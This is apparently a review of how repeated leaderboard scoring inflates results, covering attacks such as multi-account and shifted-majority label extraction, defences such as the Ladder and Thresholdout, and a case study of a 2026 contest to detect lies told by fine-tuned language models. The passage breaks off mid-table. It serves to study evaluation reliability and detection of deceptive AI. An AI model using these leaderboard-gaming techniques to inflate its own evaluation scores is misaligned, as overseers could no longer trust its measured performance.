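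The margin grows with the number of verdicts that change. Suppose a new detector reverses 20 of 400 verdicts, correcting 14 errors and introducing 6. It gains two points, which exceeds the margin of 1.1 points, so the leaderboard shows the gain. If it instead reverses 100 verdicts, correcting 54 errors and introducing 46, it also gains two points, but the margin is now 2.5 points and the leaderboard does not change. The larger margin makes sense because a net gain of eight from 100 reversals could easily be luck.

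The comparison amounts to a one-sided paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call their use of this test heuristic. The test assumes that the new entry does not depend on the test set, and they do not correct for running it many times.

Any margin hides some real progress. If a detector is truly one point better than its predecessor and differs from it on 5% of statements, its measured gain on a test of 400 statements has a standard error of 1.1 points. That gain would clear a fixed margin of two points less than one time in five, and clear the paired test's margin a little less than half the time. The paired test would also accept about 16% of changes that made no difference. Small gains add up until they pass the margin together, as they do between submissions 3 and 6 in the table, but the team cannot tell which of its changes helped.

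### The Ladder in simulation and on a past contest

Blum and Hardt tested the paired version in the simulation with 4,000 public labels, where the majority vote had produced badly misleading scores under Kaggle's system. The Ladder gives most random lists no score of their own, so they adapted the attack to combine only the lists that had improved the displayed score. The attack's public score stayed within the error expected from picking the best of k random lists. Each improvement makes the next one less likely by a constant factor, so only about log k lists enter the vote.

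They also replayed a real Kaggle contest, Photo Quality Prediction, in which 200 teams made 1,830 submissions. They used the paired version of the Ladder to rescore the 1,785 submissions they could process. The public part of the test set had 3,600 examples and the private part 8,400. Among the top ten, the Ladder swapped the sixth and eighth places on the private ranking and reordered the fifth to seventh places on the public one. Most of the top ten were too close to separate anyway, since only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the leader on the private data after correction for multiple comparisons.

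The replay shows that the Ladder would have done this contest little harm, but it can't show whether the Ladder would have prevented overfitting, because there was hardly any. Public errors were slightly higher than private ones. The teams had also made their submissions in response to Kaggle's full scores, and might have worked differently if most of their entries had earned no new score. Blum and Hardt left testing the Ladder in a live contest to later work.

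### Several accounts and nearly identical entries

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each team, so a contestant who opens a new account for every submission gets a fresh score every time. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, worked out how much this matters. For a contestant with M accounts and k submissions in total, the argument about histories gives

Pr(leaderboard error > η) ≤ 2 (2k)^(M/η + 1) exp(−η²n/2).

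The leaderboard error is then on the order of the cube root of M log k / n. Extra submissions still raise this bound only slightly, but using eight accounts instead of one doubles it. With one account per submission, the Ladder offers no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 labels, a majority vote that flipped low-scoring lists instead of discarding them reached 80% public accuracy within a thousand submissions, despite having no ability to detect deception.

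For a single account, Zheng's count of histories is tighter than Blum and Hardt's. With 400 statements and a hundred submissions, it lowers the guaranteed maximum error from 45 points to about 35. An organiser would need about 92,000 statements to guarantee an error of at most five points. Zheng's rule of thumb is 1,000 examples for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01, but it leaves out constants and logarithms, and the full inequality requires more than ten times as many.

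Platforms usually forbid multiple accounts, but the ban is hard to enforce. To avoid depending on it, Blum and Hardt suggest that the organiser run one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, and compare each new submission with the places in descending order. A team then gains nothing by opening a new account, because its entry still has to beat scores already on the board. However, a low-ranked team gets feedback relative to other teams' results instead of its own.

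Zheng also simplified the rule by dropping the separate margin. Since the display is already a multiple of η, the organiser can just show the best score so far, rounded to the nearest η. An entry then needs to beat the displayed score by only η/2. For the six submissions in the table, this version would show 22%, 20%, 18%, 16%, 16% and 16%, so the team would learn that submission 4 had helped.

The paired version has a weakness that a fixed step does not. A contestant can submit a list of guesses, half "lie" and half "honest", then change one label of each kind and resubmit. If both new labels are right, the error falls by 2/n. The margin shrinks to about 1.4/n because the lists differ on only two statements, so the leaderboard shows the improvement. The contestant has then learned two labels and can go on to the next pair. An organiser who uses the paired version therefore also needs a minimum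 margin or a check for entries that barely differ from earlier ones.

Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks does not help much either. Zheng describes a contestant with two accounts who changes one label at a time and submits from whichever account is behind. If that account overtakes the other, the new label is correct.

### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes an attack that gets around the Ladder's tendency to stop giving feedback. A contestant who knows the labels of some easy statements can get these wrong on purpose at first, then correct a few with each submission. The overall score keeps improving, so the contestant gets feedback on random guesses about the other statements almost every time. Hardt calls this the shifted majority attack and used the idea behind it to prove a limit. If a rule's feedback, whenever it gives any, is usually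 within 1/(2√n) of the measured score, its leaderboard error cannot shrink faster than about n^(−1/3). This limit applies to both of Blum and Hardt's versions of the Ladder.

Hardt's "shaky" Ladder limits overfitting by adding random noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to the score it displays. The proof that this works uses differential privacy, a condition first developed to protect personal data. A procedure meets the condition if replacing any one example in the data barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. Contestants who see only such outputs cannot learn much about any single test statement, so they cannot fit their detectors closely to it.

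This noise reduces the leaderboard error to the order of n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. If we also ignore constants, an error of 0.05 requires about 1,800 examples, compared with 8,000 at the cube-root rate. But the constants in the proof are large, and for 400 statements and a hundred submissions they make the bound exceed 100 percentage points. Hardt conjectures that a rate of n^(−1/2) may be possible, but shows that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would also mean progress on the general problem of answering adaptive questions, where researchers had been stuck for years.

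The theorem requires much more noise than was needed in simulation, where Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the attack. Hardt calls this amount small, and on a million examples it is only 0.3 percentage points. On 4,000 examples it is 4.7 points and on 400 it is 15, more than the difference between most detectors a contest would want to rank.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that the Ladder can fail badly on small medical datasets. Their attacker tries candidate variables one at a time and adds the one that caused the last improvement on the leaderboard to the model. The attacker then tests each remaining variable in combination with those already chosen, and repeats the process. In a simulation with 120 samples, split about equally between training, leaderboard and final test, none of the 1,000 variables was related to the outcome. After ten rounds, the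 Ladder displayed a mean squared error of about 0.4, although the model's true error was close to 1.

Their remedy, LadderBoot, keeps the paired test but adds noise to the displayed score. The organiser scores the entry on n statements drawn at random, with replacement, from the test set, does this b times, and displays the average. If the new entry fails the test, the leaderboard shows a new noisy score for the previous best, so a change in the displayed score no longer proves an improvement. With b = 10 the attacker could hardly find the jumps, but b = 100 and b = 1,000 added too little noise to hide them.

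For a detector with 85% accuracy on 400 statements, averaging ten draws adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. This is far less noise than in Hardt's simulation, but LadderBoot has no proof. It also needs a submission cap, because a contestant can submit the same entry many times and average out the noise. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that organisers reject repeated entries and attack their own leaderboard before the contest opens to estimate how many submissions are safe. They planned to use the method in the DREAM challenges, a series of prediction contests in biology and medicine.

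Their second contribution, the Bayesian bootstrap, matters more for lie detection because it works with AUROC. The paired t-test only works for metrics that average a loss over statements, whereas AUROC compares pairs of statements. The bootstrap gives each statement a random weight, recomputes the scores of the new entry and the previous best, and repeats this many times. The leaderboard score updates if the new entry wins in a large enough share of the repetitions. This method works for any metric that an organiser can compute on weighted data, but it takes more computation.

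### The reusable holdout

All the rules so far compare an entry with earlier entries. Thresholdout, an algorithm from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), compares an entry's score on hidden data with its score on development data, which the contestant already has. It uses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. The organiser computes each detector's accuracy on both datasets.

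1. If the two differ by less than T, plus or minus some noise, return the accuracy on the development data.
2. If they differ by more, return the accuracy on the hidden data with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
3. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Suppose T is four points. If a detector scores 86% on the development data and 84% on the hidden data, the contestant is told 86% and learns only that the two scores are close. If a detector scores 92% and 83%, the contestant is told a figure near 83% and uses up one unit of the budget. A team that rarely overfits its development data can therefore ask many questions. In theory the number can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of budget units used grows more slowly than n².

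Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 development examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary hidden set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the four-point threshold of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

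Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in these experiments than their proof allows, and they do not intend the proof's settings for practical use. With the constants in their theorem, giving a hundred answers accurate to within ten points, with a budget of one, would take about 1.4 million hidden examples. An organiser could get the same accuracy with 41,500 examples by scoring each of the hundred entries on its own fresh set of 415.

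Thresholdout also works poorly for some contests. If the leaderboard data come from different sources than the development data, most detectors will score differently on the two, and that difference alone will exhaust the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any initial estimate, not just one from development data, so a team could state the accuracy it expects and the organiser could correct it when it is wrong. In a one-sided version, only overestimates count against the budget.

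### AUROC and yes-or-no answers

*Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) extends the reusable holdout to AUROC for algorithms that developers keep modifying after release. This is harder than protecting accuracy because a single statement can affect AUROC more. In a test set of 400 statements, replacing one changes accuracy by at most 1/400. If only 80 of the statements are lies, replacing one lie with another can change AUROC by as much as 1/80, so the organiser needs about five times as much noise to hide the change.

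Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, count later work by Gossmann's group among the methods that need very large test sets or very large amounts of noise. This is a problem in medicine, where test sets are often small. Several of Feng's team work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which wants to let makers of medical software update their products safely. Their method tells the developer only whether each proposed change is approved, which is a single bit of information. The regulator approves a change only if it can reject the hypothesis that the change fails to raise AUROC by a stated amount.

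Releasing only one bit does not by itself prevent overfitting. In the first simulation, a developer started from the best possible model and tried 50 modifications on a test set of 100 examples. An evaluator who ran each test at the usual 10% significance level approved at least one harmful change in 75% of runs. By the end, the evaluator had concluded that AUROC was up by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average. This result agrees with the 2026 study of benchmarks with richer feedback.

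The correction again has to cover every test a developer could reach, and fifteen yes-or-no answers can lead to any of 32,767. The standard Bonferroni correction splits the permitted 10% chance of error equally among them, which makes each test very strict. Feng and colleagues make the tests less strict by passing on a test's share of the error allowance to the tests that may follow whenever a change passes. They relax the tests further by accounting for the similar mistakes that successive versions of a model make. In their most powerful method, the developer also files a plan of future updates in advance, and the tests become less strict the more closely the actual updates resemble the plan.

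In a second simulation, with 800 test examples, 15 tests and mostly useful changes, the plain Bonferroni correction approved two changes on average. Recycling raised the average to 4.5, and the method with a filed plan raised it to 5.5. The final model had an AUROC of 0.80 under the filed plan, compared with 0.75 under plain Bonferroni. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on records of 500 intensive-care admissions, where the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure.

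Among the methods with proven guarantees, these need test sets closest in size to those used for lie detection, but fifteen tests are far fewer than a hundred submissions would require. Splitting the allowed error probability equally over the possible histories of a hundred submissions would cover about 10³⁰ tests, and an entry would have to improve by nearly twelve standard errors to pass. Recycling and a filed plan would reduce the required improvement, if teams can say in advance roughly what they intend to try.

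## What the records of past competitions show

Deliberate attacks show how far repeated scoring can inflate a result. In real contests, where most teams are trying to build a good model, the inflation is usually small, often a point or less. However, the most reassuring records come from contests with far more test data than is available for lie detection.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

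Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. Kaggle scored 34 by accuracy, 40 by AUROC and the other 46 by log-loss or the quality of a ranked list. The difference between an entry's public and private scores is again an estimate of its adaptivity gap.

"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" plots the private accuracy of every submission against its public accuracy. If teams had mainly been fitting the public examples, public scores would have kept rising while private scores levelled off. In the four accuracy contests with the most submissions, which drew between 5,859 and 35,247 each, public and private scores rose together and stayed nearly equal. The same was true of all but one of the 34 accuracy contests. The exception was on robot surface detection, and its organisers confirmed that the public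 and private parts were not a clean random split.

Adaptation should be strongest in the top tenth of submissions by public accuracy. Among these, public and private scores still matched closely in two of the four large contests. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, where accuracy was around 55%, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about one point. In a speech recognition contest, private scores were about a point higher than public ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

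In their most sensitive check, they kept each entry's total number of mistakes fixed and calculated how often a random division of the test set would give a gap between public and private scores at least as large as the real one. Suppose a lie detector scores 86% on 400 public statements and 82% on 400 private ones, making 128 mistakes in total. A random split of those 800 statements would separate its scores by four points or more about 15% of the time. With 4,000 statements in each part, the same gap would arise by chance about once in a million splits.

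If only chance separated the scores, these probabilities (p-values) would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only one of the four large contests came close to that when all its submissions were included. In all four, the top tenth of submissions had the smallest p-values and the teams' first submissions had the largest, which is the order adaptation would produce. But with around 200,000 test examples, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The calculation also treats every entry as if it had its own random split, whereas all entries in a contest share one, so similar entries deviate together. A reviewer of Roelofs and colleagues' paper suggested a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence of mild overfitting.

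The 40 AUROC contests are closer to lie detection, and their plots looked much the same. However, Kaggle's public records give only total scores for these contests, not results on each example, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate error bars or p-values. Their evidence on AUROC is therefore weaker than their evidence on accuracy.

### The contests with little test data

In most of the accuracy contests, the average public score was within two points of the average private score, and the differences went both ways about equally. Five contests had larger gaps, with higher public scores. One was the robot contest with the faulty split, and the other four had very little test data. Of those four, one had a public part of 90 examples, two had private parts of 100 and 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people.

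Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers rather than examples of adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against it, but note that a firm recommendation would need broader research. The standard error of a score on 10,000 independent examples is a fifth of what it is on 400. A lie-detection contest with a few hundred statements per dataset is therefore more like the outliers than like the contests behind the reassuring result.

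Another reviewer objected to excluding the contest with seven people. Its organisers had put different people in the public and private test sets, which is a sensible way to test a model that must work on new people. A random split would have made the models look better than they would be in use. The reviewer had also found that adaptive overfitting was a particular problem when the data came from nearly, but not exactly, the same source.

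Lie-detection data can have the same structure, because one scenario often produces many statements. If m statements come from each scenario and the detector's errors within a scenario have a correlation of r, then n statements carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose an organiser draws 20 statements from each of 20 scenarios, and r is 0.2. The 400 statements are then worth about 83, and the standard error at 85% accuracy rises from 1.8 to 3.9 points. An organiser who counts only statements will underestimate both the noise and how much the winner's score owes to luck.

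### Changes in rank

Kaggle contestants call the change in rankings between the public and private leaderboards a shake-up. Roelofs and colleagues left these changes out of their analysis because close scores make rankings unstable even without overfitting. If a hundred detectors were equally accurate and made independent errors, the public winner would finish around 50th on average on the private data. The public leaderboard also shows only each contestant's highest public score, according to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years.

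Rankings change more in some recent contests than in others. *KohakuRAG* (2026), a paper on a document-retrieval system, analyses a contest in which one of the top ten public teams fell 12 places and some of the biggest climbers came from outside the top twenty. The paper attributes these shifts to variation between the two parts of the test data. Rankings were fairly stable in the *ICDAR 2026 Competition on Writer Identification and Pen Classification from Hand-Drawn Circles* (2026). Median accuracy there fell from 41.8% to 39.1% for identifying the writer, but only from 88.6% to 88.2% for identifying the pen.

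A small private test set can make a drop in the top entry's rank hard to interpret. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a leaderboard for search systems, found that the top entry on the public queries had an expected rank of third or fourth on the private ones, depending on the metric. But there were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so the best system could easily have dropped a few places by chance.

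*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes much stronger evidence of overfitting in a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson. One team, which said it was adjusting its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. When the organisers plotted its scores, the public curve had a sharp peak that was missing from the private one. Ranking teams on the private set kept this overfitting from deciding the winner, and a later analysis that resampled the test data found that the winner's first place was solid.

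### Rebuilding the test sets of old benchmarks

Kaggle contests last a few months, but researchers have reused some benchmarks for many years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of these, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes). They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, and tested models from about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

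These falls look like overfitting at first. But if years of tuning on the old test sets had caused them, the newer models should have lost the most, because their developers had more earlier results to learn from. In fact the newer, more accurate models lost less. On CIFAR-10, the relation between old and new accuracy was roughly

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points.

A model with 90% accuracy on the old test set would get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% would get about 88%. A five-point gain on the old images therefore corresponded to a gain of more than eight points on the new ones. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. The models' ranking hardly changed between the old and new test sets on either benchmark.

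Recht and colleagues think distribution shift caused most of the fall. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in how often human labellers had matched the images to their classes. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points between the versions, even though all the images were correctly labelled.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching procedure had made the new test set harder. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of labellers who selected them, which they estimated from a limited number of labellers. Noise in these estimates let in images that were harder than they appeared. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall unexplained. Adaptive overfitting might explain some of the remainder, but so might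 other differences between the test sets.

A rebuilt test set cannot rule out that adaptation inflated every model's score by about the same amount, because the ranking would then have stayed the same and newer models' scores would not have dropped further than older ones'. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require new data from exactly the same source. Kaggle's random splits provide such data, so the small gaps there are stronger evidence against this kind of overfitting.

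### Small leads in medical imaging

Even if no team overfits, the winner may not be the best entry. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle contests, five on diagnosing disease and three on outlining structures in images. For each contest, they used the spread of the differences between public and private scores as a measure of noise, and compared it with the winner's lead over the entry at the top 10% mark.

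In five of the eight contests, the noise was larger than the winner's lead. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private data by more than the winner's lead. That drop could reflect overfitting or a difference between the two parts of the data. The winner clearly improved on the entry at the 10% mark in only the remaining two contests.

In one of the noisy contests, entrants diagnosed schizophrenia from brain scans. According to *Cross-validation failure* (2017), it had data from 144 people, with 86 used for training, 30 for the public test and 28 for the private test. An accuracy of 80% measured on 30 people has a standard error of more than seven percentage points.

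Published research has the same problem. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, analysed 347 papers from a leading medical-imaging conference, more than 80% of which claimed to outperform earlier methods. The median improvement in the classification papers was one point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. For each paper, they estimated the probability that the top method was not really better than the runner-up. This probability was above 5% for 86% of the classification papers and above 30% for 58% of them.

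These estimates depend on how often two methods are right on the same images, because methods with similar errors are easier to compare. The papers seldom reported this overlap, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other datasets, and their conclusion held across a range of plausible values. They calculate that a test set must be at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support a claim of a one-point improvement. If the correct answers of lie detectors overlap to a similar degree, a one-point lead on 400 statements is weak evidence that one detector is better.

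### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Contest records do not show how much each team tuned its entry to the leaderboard. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, controlled the tuning themselves by training 36,000 models on five tasks. For each of eight types of model, they repeatedly split the data at random and trained 30 versions with different settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked the version that scored best on a separate validation set and the one that scored best on the test set. They measured the inflation from tuning on the test set as the difference between the two versions' test scores.

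| Task | Labels | Examples in total | Average inflation, lowest to highest of eight model types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 points |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 points |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2 | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 points |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 10 | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2 | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 points |

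The two-label text tasks are the closest to lie detection, and scores on them were inflated more when the dataset was smaller. On RTE, trying just 30 settings inflated the score by as much as 2.8 points. But in 35 of the 40 combinations of task and model type, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model type on the test set, the best one stayed in first place on all five tasks, and only two adjacent pairs swapped places. But when they tuned one type on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of 40 cases. Overfitting that affects all teams equally leaves the ranking mostly unchanged, but a team that uses the leaderboard more heavily than its rivals can gain places it has not earned.

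These settings came from random search, in which no choice depends on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues note that methods that learn from earlier results, including a person adjusting settings by hand, could overfit more. Contestants usually use earlier results to guide their choices.

### Entries that make the same mistakes

One reason honest contests overfit so little is that most entries resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas independent errors would have produced agreement on only 62%. For models of equal accuracy, the correlation between their errors is

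ρ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which gives about 0.6 here. An automated search for good CIFAR-10 models produced models that agreed on 97.5% of images. This sounds like near-identity, but they were so accurate that independent errors would already have given 93.8%, and the correlation is again about 0.6.

The effect on the winning score follows from splitting each entry's luck into a shared part and an individual part. If k entries have true accuracy p, standard error σ and correlation ρ, the score of entry i is roughly

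p + σ(√ρ Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) Z_i),

where Z₀ is the luck that all entries share, Z_i is the luck of entry i alone, and both come from the standard normal distribution. Picking the highest score exploits only the individual part, so the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For a hundred detectors with 85% accuracy on 400 statements, it falls from 4.5 points to 2.8 if the correlation is 0.6, and to 1.4 if it is 0.9.

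For two detectors with 85% accuracy to have a correlation of 0.9, they can disagree on only about 10 of 400 statements, compared with about 41 for a correlation of 0.6. Successive versions of one team's detector may be that similar, but a probe and a judge model probably are not, since the probe uses activations and the judge model uses text. Organisers can measure the correlation if they have kept the individual verdicts.

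Similarity also does not reduce the chance error that the scores share. If the test statements happen to suit the approach that most teams take, all their scores will be too high. The ranking will look stable, but each score will still have its full standard error.

### Two labels instead of a thousand

Lie detection has only two labels, so it lacks the protection that many labels give against attacks. A guess among 1,000 labels is nearly always wrong, and learning that it is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities, whereas with two labels it reveals the answer. Feldman and colleagues' most effective attack on ImageNet got around this protection by considering only the labels that a good model ranked highest for each image. Keeping two candidates per image effectively reduces the problem to two labels.

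Even so, the number of labels does not seem to be the main reason for the mild results. Standard AUROC applies to two-label problems, and the 40 AUROC contests on Kaggle showed little more overfitting than the rest. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, inflation was similar for MNIST-1D, which has ten labels, and MRPC, which has two, with about 4,000 examples each. The number of labels limits what a determined attacker can extract, but inflation from ordinary tuning seems to depend more on how noisy the scores are.

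### Teams that act only on clear gains

Building only on clear improvements, a habit that Blum and Hardt compared to the Ladder, may also protect honest teams from adaptive overfitting. Recht and colleagues considered this explanation plausible, but their results did not favour it over the alternative, that researchers choose from a fairly small range of models.

Waiting for clear gains is harder with a small test set. A team can reasonably wait for a one-point gain on 10,000 examples, but on 400 statements many real improvements are smaller than the noise, so a team that waited would seldom change anything. With a prize at stake and a deadline approaching, it may well keep a one-point gain that is mostly luck.

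Reporting separate scores for several datasets weakens the protection further, because an entry can then be the best in many different ways. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* compared two kinds of feedback in its attacks on language-model benchmarks. One revealed only new records in the overall score, while the other revealed an entry's results on each task unless an earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task. The richer feedback raised the typical worst-case inflation, averaged over four benchmarks, from 4.1 to 8.4 points, and the share of false winners from 49% to 95%.

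The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a lie-detection team could make, and the paper does not determine how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, a leaderboard that shows a score for each type of lie gives contestants the more detailed kind of feedback. A single average would reveal less, but teams would find it harder to see where their detectors fail.

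### Strategies that fit in a few words

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests a further explanation, using AI agents as the researchers. A successful machine learning approach can often be described by a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a training schedule. Someone with the usual background knowledge could rebuild it from a brief note, so little information from the test set can have reached the final model, however many scores its developer saw.

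The counting argument behind the Ladder's guarantee bounds the gap between measured and true accuracy. If 20 bits are enough to describe every choice that depended on the leaderboard, the gap is at most about 3 points on 10,000 statements, with 95% confidence. On 400 statements, the bound is 15 points.

Some lie detectors fit this description better than others. A team that uses the leaderboard only to choose its probe's network layer and threshold makes a few simple choices, while one that adds a rule to its judge's prompt after every disappointing score may end up with a long list of exceptions, some of which match only the public statements.

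### What two halves of one dataset cannot show

Roelofs and colleagues doubt that common precautions, such as limiting the reuse of test data, make machine learning more reliable, and they suspect that distribution shift is the more pressing problem. Their evidence supports the concern about shift better than the doubt about precautions. Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and based final rankings on private data, which gave contestants a reason not to tune their models to the public score. The records include no similar contests without these rules, so they cannot show how much the rules helped.

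A private set also loses its value if organisers keep reporting scores on it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives the example of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

The larger limitation is that a random split puts a dataset's flaws into both parts. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe chest X-rays of collapsed lungs in which some patients already have a drain fitted to treat the condition. A model that has learned to spot the drain will score well on both the public and private parts but will miss untreated patients. Likewise, a lie detector that only recognises an assigned role or a trained reflex would get similar scores on both parts.

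Varoquaux and Cheplygina therefore recommend that contests hold out several whole datasets rather than part of one. This exposes a detector that depends on the quirks of a single source, but it loses the clean measurement that a random split provides. To get both benefits, an organiser would need a private sample from the leaderboard's source as well as the new datasets.

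## The 2026 lie-detection contest as a case

Aletheia's Quest based its final rankings on ten whole datasets that contestants had not seen, much as Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend. While it ran, however, teams could submit a new detector to the public leaderboard every half hour, and some prizes depended on leaderboard position. EleutherAI (2026) published a detailed account of competing in the contest, which shows how one team used the leaderboard and what readers can and cannot infer about overfitting from its scores.

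### Organisers, data and rules

Cadenza Labs, a lie-detection research group, led the contest with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models. The philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences funded the contest, and Amazon Web Services gave further support. The organisers wanted to know which methods detect lies best, and how much access to a model's internals adds to what a detector can learn from text.

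Nine independent teams produced the data. In its call for proposals in March 2026, Cadenza Labs asked for lies that models had generated themselves and told teams to keep their datasets private until the contest ended. Each accepted team received $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 if it delivered what it had agreed with the organisers. If all nine received the full amount, the new data cost $243,000, nearly five times the $50,000 prize pool.

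The organisers planned to run the contest from June 29 to July 26, but it seems to have lasted slightly longer, since EleutherAI counts 31 days. The contest had a black-box and a white-box track, and detectors in both could use a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. Detectors had no internet access and had to finish each dataset of 400 statements within 30 minutes. They returned a score and a yes-or-no verdict for every transcript.

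The suspects came from three model families, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super, and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. Some were variants fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. The variants lied in different styles. Some versions of Gemma told comic lies, such as that Somalia is a kind of pasta, while others gave terse false answers.

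The call for proposals had named Liars' Bench as the validation data, but the labels for Liars' Bench are public. The leaderboard instead used two validation sets, Iris and Notus, which were hidden from contestants. The top ten entries in the final ranking won prizes, provided they beat the organisers' baselines. Contestants could also win weekly prizes for leaderboard position and judges' awards for novelty and scalability.

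Teams submitted their code, not just their predictions, and Cadenza Labs said in advance that it would publish every submission under an open-source licence. This gave some protection against the label-extracting attacks that theorists study, because a program that returned arbitrary verdicts to probe the hidden labels would be easy to recognise once it was public.

### How many statements stood behind a score

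"400 rows" could mean 400 statements per validation set, shared among three model families, or 400 for each combination of family and set. The published scores are strong evidence for the second reading. If each combination has 200 lies and 200 honest statements, balanced accuracy is a multiple of 0.0025, so a value rounded to three decimals cannot end in 1, 4, 6 or 9. EleutherAI lists 48 balanced accuracies, for eight detectors on six combinations, and none ends in any of those digits. If the last digits were random, the chance of this would be far less than one in a million.

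The leaderboard therefore almost certainly used 2,400 statements, half of them lies. For a detector with EleutherAI's white-box scores, the mean AUROC over the six combinations has a standard error of about half a point if the statements are independent.

### A month on the leaderboard

Thirty teams signed up, but only three submitted anything in the first week and only 19 by the end. One of the first three, called yy, posted a black-box balanced accuracy of 0.90. EleutherAI had 0.71, and no white-box entry that week did as well as yy's. The organisers later disqualified yy's entry because it used a stronger judge than the rules allowed. By then, the score had encouraged EleutherAI to concentrate on black-box methods.

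The mathematics of adaptive overfitting usually concerns what a team learns from its own scores. In this contest, EleutherAI changed its research plan because of a rival's score, which came from a method that nobody was allowed to use. The change turned out well, although the team's final black-box entry, which used the permitted judge, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.832. A false score could just as easily have drawn teams towards a method that didn't work. Organisers can avoid this by checking an entry's eligibility before displaying its score.

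In the second week, five teams submitted to the white-box leaderboard and four to the black-box one. EleutherAI raised its black-box score to 0.82, and by the end of the week its best balanced accuracy was 0.87, after 26 submissions. SAIN, a team from Groningen, had reached 0.83. A week later, EleutherAI had reached 0.890 and SAIN was still at 0.83.

The organisers then changed the leaderboard metric from balanced accuracy to AUROC, which the rules had named as the metric for the final ranking before the contest began. The change makes progress harder to follow. SAIN went from a balanced accuracy of 0.833 to an AUROC of around 0.90 in the fourth week, but part of that rise may come from the change of metric. EleutherAI's white-box entry had a balanced accuracy of 0.890 and an AUROC of 0.945.

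On the last day, SAIN submitted a rapid series of small improvements and took the lead in both tracks, with an AUROC of roughly 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box. EleutherAI finished with 0.945 and 0.926. Excluding disqualified entries, EleutherAI had led the white-box track for about 30 of the 31 days and the black-box for more than 25.

### Scores on Iris and Notus

The scores below are averages over the three model families, calculated from the separate results that EleutherAI published.

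| Detector | Access | AUROC, Iris | AUROC, Notus | Balanced accuracy, Iris | Balanced accuracy, Notus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline judge | black-box | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.821 | 0.541 |
| Baseline, unrelated questions | black-box | 0.587 | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.523 |
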